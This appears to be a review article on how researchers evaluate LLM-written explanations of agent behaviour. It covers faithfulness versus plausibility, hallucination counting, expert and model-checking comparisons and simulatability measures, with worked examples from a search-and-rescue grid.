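# Evaluating model-generated explanations of agent behaviour: user studies and faithfulness measures

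## What is being judged when a model explains an agent's action?

Explanations of agent behaviour are short, plain-language accounts of why a robot, a game-playing program or a software agent did what it did. After a failure, an operator may want one to help decide whether to try again, retrain the agent or report a fault. Researchers used to produce these explanations from templates, or with small networks trained on human examples. Since 2023 they have increasingly used large language models (LLMs), which can write a fluent reason for almost any action, whether or not it is correct. Much of the research on these explanations therefore concerns how to judge them.

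### Agents, policies and explainers

An *agent* is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. The *state* is the situation at one moment in the form the agent receives it, such as the position of every piece on a board or a list of the rooms a robot has visited. In a toy example from the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 units, and then chooses again. The agent's *policy*, usually written π, is the rule that links states to actions. The action at time t is π(s_t), where s_t is the state at that time. In reinforcement learning, the agent arrives at its policy by trial and error, keeping what brings more reward over the long run. The policy is often a neural network, a large set of numbers that turns a state into an action but contains no stated reasons for it.

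An *external explainer* is a separate model that explains an agent's action using the agent's observed states and actions. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the agent's policy. They then took the branch that leads to the agent's action in a given state and gave it to an LLM to turn into prose. This works even if the agent can't use language. A *self-explanation* comes from the model that took the action, as when a user asks an LLM agent why it deleted a file and the agent answers.

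Explanations also differ in scope. They can be *local*, covering one decision, or *global*, covering a whole policy (*TREX*, 2026). In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) produced a global explanation by giving an LLM the log of 50 runs by an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door. The LLM's summary described "a pattern of turning towards the nearest key or door". Such a summary can hold for nearly every run and still leave one odd move unexplained. *STACHE* (2025) argues for local explanations using the example of a taxi agent that generally drives well but then turns into a wall.

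### An engineer moves east

Zhang and colleagues tested their explainer in a simulated search-and-rescue task, and one situation from it shows most of what makes explanations hard to judge. After a disaster, a medic and an engineer search a grid of 20 rooms, four across and five down. The medic can rescue victims, and the engineer can remove rubble, which may hide a victim but does not block movement. On each turn, an agent either moves to an adjacent room or does its special job. The agents learn what a room contains only when one of them visits it. A pair of numbers identifies each room, with the first increasing to the east and the second to the south.

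The researchers programmed the agents with known behaviours so that they could check explanations against a true answer. Under a *rubble-first* policy, the engineer clears rubble as soon as the team finds it. Under an *explore-first* policy, the engineer leaves all rubble alone until the team has visited every room. (The 2025 paper calls these policies Rescue and Search. An earlier version, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), calls them Exploit and Explore.) In the situation considered here, the engineer moves east from room (1, 0), in the top row, to room (2, 0). Either policy would produce that move.

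To make this concrete, suppose that room (2, 1), just south of the engineer's destination, contains rubble, and that room (3, 0), just east of it, is still unexplored. An explainer that took the engineer for a rubble-first agent might write:

> The engineer moves east to room (2, 0) because there is rubble in room (2, 1). Moving east brings the engineer next to the rubble, so that it can clear it.

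An explainer that took it for an explore-first agent might write:

> The engineer moves east to room (2, 0) because room (3, 0) is still unexplored. This brings the engineer next to the unexplored room so that it can search there.

Both explanations read well and correctly locate the rubble and the unexplored room, and the move does bring the engineer next to both. They differ only in the reason they give for the move, and which reason is true depends on the engineer's policy. Zhang and colleagues also included a *fixed* behaviour, in which the agents ignore rubble, victims and unexplored rooms and follow a set pattern of movement. If that pattern led the engineer east at this point, both reasons would be false.

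| The engineer's actual policy | Its next move | Rubble explanation | Exploration explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble-first | South, to the rubble | True reason | False reason |
| Explore-first | East, to the unexplored room | False reason | True reason |
| Fixed pattern | Whatever the pattern dictates | False reason | False reason |

In the 2023 experiments, both the language model and the human participants tended to assume that the agent would deal with rubble first. That is a sensible guess about a rescue worker, but when the engineer is exploring instead, the false explanation may sound better than the true one.

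The slides used to train participants in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 study contain another case of this kind. A medic moves west into a room with a victim in it, and the explanation is that the medic is on its way to carry out a rescue and that this is the best decision available. The animation then shows the medic going straight past the victim. Because the victim was there, a reader who checked the explanation against the map would have found nothing wrong with it.

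### Faithful, plausible, correct, useful

The standard terms for this problem come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language-processing models in general. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its decision. If the engineer is exploring, the rubble explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this combination could be the worst of all in some settings. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the program actually reached the forecast.

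They concluded from the distinction that a test of faithfulness should not rely on people's judgement of an explanation's quality. People need the explanation because they do not understand the model, so they cannot judge whether it reports the model's reasoning accurately. They can only say whether it convinces them. The rule seems right for anyone who sees only the grid and the move east. It needs some care when people also see what the agent does next, as the viewers of the medic's animation did. Those viewers can catch a false reason, but they do so from the agent's behaviour, not from the quality of the text.

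It is harder to say what an explanation should be faithful *to*. If an engineer runs on a handwritten rule, we can read the rule and compare the explanation with it. A neural network contains no line that amounts to "explore first", and Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreement in the literature on what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. One workable definition is that a factor is part of the reason if changing it would change the action. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so someone can always find a case where it doesn't match the model. They preferred to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or range of inputs. For example, an explanation could be right that the engineer is looking for unexplored rooms but wrong about which room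 it is heading for.

*Correctness* is agreement with independently established facts, so how demanding it is depends on which facts are used. If they cover only the contents of the rooms, the rubble explanation passes regardless of what the engineer is doing, but once they include the engineer's real goal, checking correctness is close to checking faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues instructed an LLM to rank explanations using a definition of correctness as "faithfulness to the facts" in a reference explanation, which is not faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

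A *hallucination* is a statement that is false of the state, the environment or the agent, or that does not follow from them. Examples are placing a victim in an empty room and claiming that the engineer went east because rubble blocked the way south, when rubble blocks nothing in this grid. LLMs tended to assume that it does, and Zhang and colleagues had to correct this in their instructions. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), the first paper in this line of work, Zhang, Guo and colleagues counted factual errors and incorrect assumptions separately. This is good practice because the rubble explanation of an exploring engineer contains no factual error about the grid but one incorrect assumption about the agent. Two studies that count differently could report quite different hallucination rates for the same texts.

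*Usefulness* is whether the explanation helps someone do something, such as predict the agent, repair it or decide when to step in. Zhang and colleagues conceded in 2025 that their explanations are not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process, but argued that an explanation need only be faithful enough to be useful. They compared it with the rough ideas people use to anticipate what other people, or their pets, will do. This defence is fair, but how far it holds depends on the user's purpose. An operator who accepts the rubble explanation while the engineer is exploring will expect the engineer to turn south and will be wrong one move later.

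Jacovi and Goldberg used an invented example to show that an explanation's usefulness is not a measure of its faithfulness. In the example, a system highlights the words in a text that a model supposedly relied on, but it actually picks random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight is fabricated. The example is extreme, but any link between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect.

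The opposite failure is also possible. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that an explanation may follow a model's decision process faithfully and still be too technical for anyone to act on. In the search-and-rescue work, one decision-tree branch that the researchers included in the LLM's instructions as a worked example consists of 32 statements, many of them like "engineer is not in room (3, 3)". The branch lists exactly which conditions the tree tested, but few people would call it an explanation.

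### From rationalization to self-explanation

Early work on generated explanations for agents made no claim to faithfulness. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They argued that people often lack conscious access to the causes of their own actions and make up something plausible when pressed, and that others accept these accounts as giving some insight into the speaker's mind. A machine could offer similar explanations quickly and in everyday language, but the researchers said that these need not represent how the algorithm decides.

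The researchers tested their method on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. Twelve people played it while thinking aloud, which gave 225 pairs of an action and a remark. They used these pairs to build a grammar that could generate many more similar remarks, and trained a network to translate game states into sentences. On three maps, the network produced a remark of the right type for 69% to 80% of test cases, while always choosing the most common type would have scored at most about 20%. These scores measure whether a remark suits the situation as a human player might describe it, regardless of the computation behind the frog's actions.

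*Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) describes a later version in which the gap is easy to see. The agent received only a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog. One explanation generator received the same window, and another received the whole screen, including things the agent did not take into account. For a move to the right, the explanation based on the small window mentioned cars to the left and in front. The one based on the whole screen mentioned wanting to be "more centered" to have time to react to cars from either side. The agent had learned by a method that keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action, and that table contains no wish to be centred.

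In 2023 Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained translator with an LLM, GPT-4, which needed only written instructions and a few examples. They also claimed more for their explanations, because the decision tree ties each one to what the agent does in other states. But the tree only approximates the policy, so they described its rules as ones the agent "may have reasoned with", which puts their explanations somewhere between a rationalization and a report.

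LLM agents have since made self-explanation common and revived the idea of rationalization. Herrewijnen and colleagues treat self-explanations as the product of an LLM's ability to justify decisions. They doubt that these explanations are faithful, partly because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about that process. They add that asking an LLM to explain itself may change what it decides, a complication that did not arise with *Frogger*. Cheah, Siegel and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to make self-explanations more faithful by using existing measures of faithfulness as a reward, so that a model learns to disclose the factors that affected its decisions. What these measures capture matters a good deal if developers are going to train models on them.

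### Tests on people and tests on the agent

Explanations can be tested on people or on the agent. Tests on people collect ratings of satisfaction or trust, choices between two explanations, or scores on a task that the explanation should make easier. These tests can establish whether an explanation is plausible and useful. Tests on the agent compare the explanation with a goal that the researchers know, or change the situation and rerun the policy. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a survival game. If the explanation is that an agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, researchers can remove everything related to iron from the state and see whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. If it does, the test has refuted the explanation.

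The same approach works for the engineer, but the choice of change matters. A researcher can move the rubble to room (0, 1), in the west, and leave the unexplored room where it is. A rubble-first engineer should then stop going east, while an explore-first engineer should still go east. Deleting the rubble is a worse test, because a rubble-first engineer with nothing to clear may well go exploring and move east anyway, which would wrongly count against the rubble explanation.

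Prediction tasks combine features of user studies and faithfulness measures. A person, or an LLM standing in for one, reads the explanation and predicts the engineer's next move. The prediction is right if it matches the move the engineer actually makes. Jacovi and Goldberg did not want human judgments of quality in a test of faithfulness, but they included this kind of simulation among the ways researchers had tried to measure it.

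## Does the explanation match what the agent was known to be doing?

To judge whether an explanation is right, an evaluator needs an independent answer to compare it with. Some researchers program the agent themselves, so they know its intent in advance. Others ask experts to watch the agent and describe what it is doing, or build a formal model of the environment from which a program can compute facts. These methods give answers to different questions, so an explanation can pass one check and fail another.

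### Copying the policy into a decision tree

In the search-and-rescue work, the LLM that writes the explanation never sees the agent's program, only one branch of the decision tree that Zhang and colleagues fit to imitate it. If π* is the agent's policy, the tree is

π̂ = argmin_{π ∈ Π} E[L(s, a, π)]

where Π is the set of trees under consideration, s and a are states and the agent's actions in them, and L is a penalty for choosing differently from the agent. A tree that learns only from the agent's own runs has a weakness. One wrong move can take it to a state that the agent never visited, where its next choice is likely to be worse. The researchers therefore used DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm that lets the tree act, collects the states it reaches, adds the agent's choices in those states to the data and fits the tree again. This requires a policy that can be run on demand, which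 is rather more than the "observed states and actions" that the 2025 abstract mentions.

The researchers build the tree once per agent. To explain a move, they take the branch, or *decision path*, that matches the current state. The tests along this path are mostly about which rooms the team has explored for an explore-first engineer, and mostly about where the rubble is for a rubble-first engineer. A template turns the path into sentences.

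The LLM then receives a description of the environment, a note on what the path means, a few worked examples, and the path and action to be explained. According to the note in the 2023 instructions, the agent "may not be making optimal decisions", and if something important in the state is missing from the path, the agent may not be taking it into account. The LLM can use this to infer that an engineer is ignoring visible rubble.

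For comparison, the researchers either replaced the path with a sample of the agent's past states and actions or gave the LLM no data on the agent's behaviour.

### Accuracy against a known intent

Because the agents in these tests ran on handwritten rules, a domain expert could score GPT-4's explanations against the rule that produced each move. *Strategy* is whether the explanation identifies the overall behaviour, such as exploring before clearing rubble. *Category* is whether it names the right type of target (rubble, a victim or an unexplored room), and *goal* is whether it names the exact target, including the room. Suppose the explanation is that the engineer moved south to get closer to rubble in room (0, 4). If the engineer then turns east and clears rubble in room (1, 1), the explanation has the right category but the wrong goal.

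The expert scored 20 explanations for each combination of policy, situation and input, ten about the medic and ten about the engineer. A situation was *ambiguous* if the rubble-first and explore-first policies would make the same move now but different moves next, as with the engineer's move east. The table gives the percentage correct for strategy, category and goal, in that order.

| Policy and situation | Decision path | Sampled states and actions | No behaviour data |
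|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble-first, target further away | 70 / 75 / 75 | 75 / 80 / 75 | 25 / 25 / 25 |
| Rubble-first, target one step away | 100 / 100 / 100 | 75 / 75 / 75 | 90 / 95 / 95 |
| Rubble-first, ambiguous | 90 / 85 / 85 | 60 / 75 / 75 | 70 / 75 / 75 |
| Explore-first, target further away | 90 / 75 / 25 | 40 / 5 / 5 | 20 / 30 / 15 |
| Explore-first, target one step away | 100 / 100 / 70 | 70 / 95 / 95 | 40 / 90 / 90 |
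| Explore-first, ambiguous | 90 / 80 / 35 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 5 / 0 |
| Fixed pattern (strategy only) | 80 | 5 | 0 |

The most striking result is for exploring agents in ambiguous situations, where GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 explanations when given the decision path, but in none when given sampled behaviour or no behaviour data. Zhang and colleagues found that only the path was strong enough evidence to override the model's assumption that the agent would deal with rubble and victims first. Twenty explanations is a small sample, but the gap is far too large to be chance. A result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 68% to 99%, and 0 out of 20 with a rate of at most about 17%. The difference between 70% and 75% in the top row, however, is a single explanation and could easily be chance.

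Without behaviour data, GPT-4 could not know the policy in an ambiguous situation, since both policies produce the same move, but guessing at random between the two would have been right about half the time. With the same assumption, the model scored 70% for strategy when the agent really was rubble-first. The explore-first and fixed-pattern agents make the test informative, because an explainer that knew nothing about the agent would have looked reasonably good if the researchers had tested only agents that behave as one would expect of rescuers.

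The results for goals are much weaker. For exploring agents in ambiguous situations, GPT-4 used the path to identify the right strategy 90% of the time but the right room only 35% of the time. Zhang and colleagues write that the path gave the most accurate explanations in every case except rubble-first agents with a target further away. Their figures show another exception. When an exploring agent was one step from its target, GPT-4 identified the right room in 70% of cases with the path, against 95% with sampled behaviour and 90% with no behaviour data. A move that ends in an unexplored room largely reveals the target, and a long list of tests on other rooms may have made GPT-4 less likely to use that clue.

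The 2025 revision repeats the accuracies from 2023, so both versions report a single set of measurements on GPT-4, which has long since been surpassed. The revision adds three models from the same era (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling) and two more games, but an LLM ranked the explanations there. Newer models can take in far more than a handful of past actions, so the comparison with sampled behaviour might well come out differently today. A more lasting limitation is that this kind of scoring needs agents with handwritten rules, whereas the method is meant for neural networks too.

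### What counts as a hallucination

The 2023 study also reports hallucination rates for the seven rows of the table above. They ranged from 0% to 15% with the decision path and from 12% to 60% with no behaviour data. For the fixed-pattern agents, the rate was higher with sampled behaviour (57%) than with no behaviour data (30%). Zhang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their first study, of 30 explanations, in which only five sampled states and actions fitted into GPT-4's input. They attributed this to GPT-4 making more cautious claims when it had no information about the agent, so that it made fewer mistakes but was less useful.

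A low hallucination rate can mean that the explanations make few specific claims, or that annotators did not count the most important error, a false account of the agent's intent. For exploring agents in ambiguous situations, explanations written without behaviour data had a hallucination rate of only 22%, although none of the 20 identified the strategy and only one named the right type of target. The rate would have been far higher if annotators had counted every false account of intent as a hallucination.

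It helps to separate false claims by what they are about, because evaluators need different information to catch them:

- Anyone with the map can check a claim about the *state*, such as where the victims are.
- To check a claim about the *environment's rules*, such as whether rubble blocks movement, the evaluator needs the simulator or its documentation.
- To check a claim about the *agent's intent*, such as whether the engineer is heading for the rubble, the evaluator needs to know something about the policy.

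The first study's category of incorrect assumptions could include false claims about both rules and intent, but these need different fixes. Adding a sentence to the LLM's instructions can correct a mistaken rule for every agent in the environment, while a mistaken intent must be corrected separately for each agent.

### Asking experts who have watched the agent

When an agent has no programmed intent, researchers often rely instead on people who have watched it. Admoni and colleagues did this for SySLLM, which summarises a whole policy. A rule-based program first turns every observation and action into a sentence, such as a description of the objects in view or "move forward". GPT-4 Turbo then receives the log of 50 runs, a description of the task and instructions for the summary.

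Because the model writes a different summary each time, the researchers generated ten and converted each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged the ten vectors and kept the summary whose distance from the average ranked fifth. Summaries close to the average tend to be general, while those far from it include more detail about particular situations. This procedure picks a typical summary, but it can't remove an error that most of the ten share.

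To check the summaries, the researchers recruited six experts, all graduate students who had trained reinforcement-learning agents. Three experts assessed each agent. They watched a roughly 120-second video of it and wrote a summary, following instructions similar to the LLM's. The researchers then split all the summaries into key points and gave each expert point 1 if the SySLLM summary contained it, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. The average of these scores is *recall*, or how much of what the expert noticed is in the generated summary. The experts then used the same scale to judge the SySLLM points they had not mentioned themselves. The average over all the SySLLM points is *precision*, or how much of the generated summary the expert accepts.

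Suppose an expert makes four points about the agent that looks for a key and unlocks a door:

- It heads for the nearest key. (The summary agrees: 1.)
- It goes to the door once it has the key. (The summary agrees: 1.)
- It wastes few moves except near walls. (The summary mentions only the efficiency: 0.5.)
- It sometimes turns on the spot. (The summary does not mention this: 0.)

Recall is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. Suppose the summary makes five points. Three earned 1, 1 and 0.5 above. The expert accepts the fourth on reflection (1) and rejects the fifth (0), so precision is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.70.

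Across six agents, Admoni and colleagues reported a mean recall of 0.814 and a mean precision of 0.819. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), the version published the following year, added two agents from Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game, which raised the means to 0.840 and 0.839. Scores varied a good deal between experts. For the agent that unlocks the door, the same summary had a recall of 0.500 against one expert's points and 0.917 against another's. The 2026 version also reports that the experts gave identical scores 70% of the time and that inter-rater agreement, corrected for chance matches, was 0.72. That correction should lower the raw figure, so the two numbers are slightly inconsistent unless the statistic counted near misses as partial agreement.

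### Is an unmatched point a hallucination?

The researchers treat precision as a way to spot hallucinations. Their example is the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which all three experts rejected. They called this "a possible hallucination" in the 2025 preprint, but dropped "possible" in the 2026 version and called it a rare hallucination.

The earlier wording seems more accurate. The experts had seen about two minutes of video, while GPT-4 Turbo had a log of 50 runs. A pattern that appears in one run out of ten could easily be missing from the video, so an expert may reject it only because they haven't seen it. The rejected claim, that the agent checks for a wall, has a different problem, because it can't be confirmed from any video. The log describes whatever is in view at every step, and the LLM may have mistaken these descriptions for a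 record of what the agent was attending to.

Precision can also be too high, because the experts did not have to come up with the extra points themselves. They only had to decide whether they agreed with a plausible claim about an agent they had watched briefly. It's hard to say which effect is larger, but for many claims the researchers could avoid both by using a program to check the claim against the log. For example, one summary states that the door-opening agent usually finishes in 15 to 25 steps, and the measured mean over 500 runs was 20.25.

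Comparing claims with performance figures works less well when the claim is not about performance. The 2026 version pairs the claim "Jumps gap consistently", about an agent that has to get past a strip of lava, with a success rate of 100%. Agents in this game can't jump, so they walk through an opening in the lava. The phrase may be loose wording, but read literally it is a false claim about the rules, and that error can't be detected from the success rate.

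Experts can agree with a summary that misses the agent's known policy, as happened with the random agent in Crafter. This agent picks each action with equal probability, so it has no intent. Its summary had the highest precision of the eight, 0.929, yet the points printed from it describe a "Poor Survival Strategy", "Predictable Behavior" and a failure to learn from past mistakes, and none of them mentions that the agent acts at random. Much of this is a fair description of what happens in the game, but it is wrong about why it happens, and an engineer who read it might look for a flaw in a strategy that does not exist.

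### Computing the facts with a model checker

Some claims in an explanation can be checked exactly if the environment is small enough. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) did this with model checking, a software verification technique in which a program examines every state a system can reach. The technique needs a formal model of the environment that lists the states, the available actions and the probability of each outcome. On slippery ground, for instance, a step to the right might succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise carry the agent sideways.

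From this model, the checker computes V(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s under any policy. It also computes Q(s, a), the probability of reaching the goal if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The best action has the highest Q, and a state with V(s) = 0 is a dead end. Suppose Q is 0.7 for moving right and 0.4 for moving down. An explanation that the agent moved down because this gave it the best chance of reaching the goal is then false, and the checker can establish this without expert judgement.

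The researchers tested LLMs on the facts from which explanations are built, rather than grading whole explanations. They asked ten types of question, such as which action is best or worst, how likely success is, which of two states is safer, and whether every successful run must pass through a given state. The seven environments included a slippery grid, the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, a stock-trading task and the control of a dam. For each type of question, the researchers aimed to use the 20 states where they expected the most mistakes. Qwen3.5, a reasoning model, passed 85% of the tests on average and Gemma 4 31B passed 70%. Random answers scored 51%, and Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, scored 43%.

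The small model's below-chance average is less reliable than it looks. In four of the environments, even the random answers scored exactly 0% or 100% on the questions that compare two states for promise or safety. That would be almost impossible over 20 questions, so these scores must be based on very few cases. They still count as much as the other scores in the averages. Without these scores, Gemma 3 1B averages 50% and random answers 47%, so the model is no longer below chance. The larger models hardly change, at 83% for Qwen3.5 and 72% for Gemma 4.

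Gross and Spieker argue that passing these tests is necessary for faithful explanations, because a model that gets the facts wrong cannot explain any policy in that environment. This is slightly too strong, since "The engineer is heading for an unexplored room" can be a faithful explanation even if the LLM cannot identify the optimal move. Passing is not sufficient either. They acknowledge that a model that passes may still play badly, and that its wording may not reflect its own computation. The tests also check answers against optimal play, but real agents often play differently. An LLM could answer every question about the search-and-rescue grid correctly and still wrongly attribute an exploring engineer's move to the rubble.

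The scores differed between environments, which casts doubt on the researchers' hope that they will indicate how far to trust the same LLMs where no formal model exists. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river-crossing puzzle, whose solution is widely available online, but 59% on a job-scheduling task, where random answers scored 53%. Part of the gap may be due to memorisation of the puzzle's solution rather than an ability to work out an unfamiliar environment.

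### Explaining a failure or remembering the game

Two of the same researchers also worked on *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, 2026), which looked for this kind of memory. The study collected 91 failures by trained agents, 47 from Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice and can fall into a hole, and 44 from Lunar Lander, where it has to land a spacecraft. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 each explained every failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a long one, which produced 546 explanations. The example prompt for Frozen Lake contains the last two states and the last action, and the one for Lunar Lander contains the last 50 steps. The short version gave little else, while the long version added the game's documentation.

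GPT-5 scored each generated explanation for correctness by comparing it with one written by a person, which was treated as the right answer. It also rated qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. One of the researchers then read all the explanations and found the scores mostly reliable. However, GPT-5 was also grading its own explanations, so its narrow lead over DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence that it explains better. Explanations from short prompts scored better overall, mainly because they were more concise and followed the instructions more closely. Llama 3.2 was the only model whose correctness improved with the documentation.

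To test whether the models were relying on memory, the researchers removed every mention of Lunar Lander and reversed the order of the numbers describing the spacecraft. Correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2, but the judge rated their explanations as more concise and more helpful than before. Without a reference answer, these results would have looked like an improvement. DeepSeek-R1 improved on every measure, including correctness.

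The researchers conclude that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 may have been relying on what they remembered of the game. That is plausible, but a model can also use the game's name to identify the rules, which it needs to explain a failure properly. Removing the name would therefore reduce correctness whether the model had been reciting a typical crash or using its knowledge of the game to interpret the numbers. A better test might keep the rules in the prompt but change them, for example by reversing the effect of the side engines, so that a remembered explanation would be wrong and one based on the data would be right.

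### Which false claims each check catches

The human reference in the failure study describes why an agent crashed, which may have little to do with what its policy was responding to. The four checks therefore differ most in how they treat intent.

| Check | False claim about the state | False claim about the rules | False claim about the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a handwritten policy | Yes, if the annotator consults the map | Yes, if the annotator knows the rules | Yes, down to the particular room |
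| Experts with a video | Yes, if the video shows it | Yes, if the experts know the game | Only if the agent's behaviour gives it away |
| Model checking of optimal play | No, because the prompt supplies the state | Yes, through consequences such as dead ends | No |
| Comparison with a person's explanation of a failure | Yes, if it contradicts the reference | Yes, if it contradicts the reference | Only if the person knew the intent |

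Model checking could reveal more about an agent's intent than it has so far. Gross and Spieker note that a checker can analyse a particular policy in the same way as optimal play. Once the policy is fixed, only chance affects what happens in the model, so the checker can compute how likely the agent is to reach a given state. For example, it could compute the probability that the engineer clears the rubble before entering another unexplored room. If that probability were close to zero, the rubble explanation would be hard to defend, even if nobody could read the policy. The experiments covered only optimal play, and the approach would need a formal model of the environment, which is rarely available outside small simulated worlds.

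## Does the explanation help an observer predict the agent?

Most agents have no handwritten rule or formal model to check an explanation against, but an explanation can also be tested through prediction. Someone who knows the real reason for an action should be better at predicting what the agent will do in similar situations, and those predictions can be checked against what the agent does. *Simulatability* is how well an observer, either a person or a language model, can predict the agent's behaviour after reading the explanation.

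### Prediction with and without the explanation

An observer may predict well without any help, so the test has two rounds. First the observer sees a situation, what the agent did in it, and a changed version of the situation, the *counterfactual*, and predicts what the agent will do there. Then the observer reads the explanation of the original action and predicts again. If A is the share of correct predictions, the *simulatability gain* is

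gain = A_with − A_without

An observer who is already right most of the time has little room to improve. The *normalized simulatability gain* allows for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Suppose an observer predicts 100 of the engineer's moves in the search-and-rescue task and gets 80 right without explanations and 86 right with them. The gain is 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06, and the normalized gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors. For an observer who started at 0.50, the same gain of 0.06 would give a normalized gain of only 0.12.

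The 30% is a net figure, so the explanations may have corrected ten wrong predictions and made four correct ones wrong. The normalized gain has an upper limit of 1 but no matching lower limit. If explanations lower an observer's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70, the score is −2. When an agent is already easy to predict, a few lucky or unlucky guesses can therefore change the score a lot.

### Why the observer predicts a different situation

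The comparison with and without the explanation comes from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The observer, a small language model, predicted another model's answer to the same question that the explanation was about, so the explanation may give the answer away. For example, one multiple-choice question is about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The explanation is that they are "likely to be exhausted", so anyone can pick "exhaustion" without learning how the model reached it. The researchers estimated that even explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

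One way to adjust for explanations that leak the answer is to split the cases by whether the observer could guess the answer from the explanation alone, then average the two groups' gains in accuracy with equal weight. If 90 leaking explanations have a gain of 0.20 and 10 others have a gain of zero, the ordinary gain is 0.18 but the adjusted gain is 0.10. Equal weighting stops the leaking explanations from dominating the score, but a handful of cases can then determine half of it.

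Another solution is to ask about a different input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea, called *counterfactual simulatability*, to free-form explanations. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In one real case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, but then said it was not hard to find pork belly there. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

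Chen and colleagues used language models to write the related questions. For a set of yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, human annotators then decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers discarded questions for which it implied none. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer, and *generality* is how varied those questions are. Precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Raters agreed moderately well on how plausible the explanations were (0.39), but their ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01).

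The measure doesn't include a round of questions without the explanation, so a precision of 80% is hard to interpret on its own. A reader might have done nearly as well on yes-or-no questions without the explanation.

### Eighteen models explain their decisions

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) combined the counterfactuals with the missing baseline and introduced the normalized gain. In January 2026, they tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Newer models have since replaced the strongest of these.

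The questions came from seven datasets, each supplying 1,000 pairs of an original question and a counterfactual. Six are tables of records about people. The model had to decide from a short description whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, whether breast cancer had returned, whether an employee would soon leave, whether someone earned over $50,000, or whether a bank customer had signed up for a deposit account. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of trolley problems in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The model answered each original question and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the counterfactual, first without the explanation and then with it.

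All of these are single decisions between two options. An agent's actions also change the situations it meets later, so a small misunderstanding of its policy can grow over a long run, and this design can't detect that. (A benchmark set in the survival game Crafter also scores explanations by prediction, with an agent that does act over time.)

Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Some examples:

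| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The last column does not rank the models by honesty, because models that were already easy to predict without explanations tend to score lower. Claude Opus 4.5 scores lower than the much smaller Gemma 3 4B for this reason, even though readers of Claude's explanations predicted Claude slightly better than readers of Gemma's explanations predicted Gemma. Normalizing reduces this effect but does not remove it.

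The normalized gain also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on Moral Machines, where some models' explanations made the observer's predictions less accurate. Gemma 3 12B's gain there was −30.4%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from Qwen 3 32B and estimated that a perfect observer would have reached a normalized gain of 77.8%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

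### Explanations that mislead every observer

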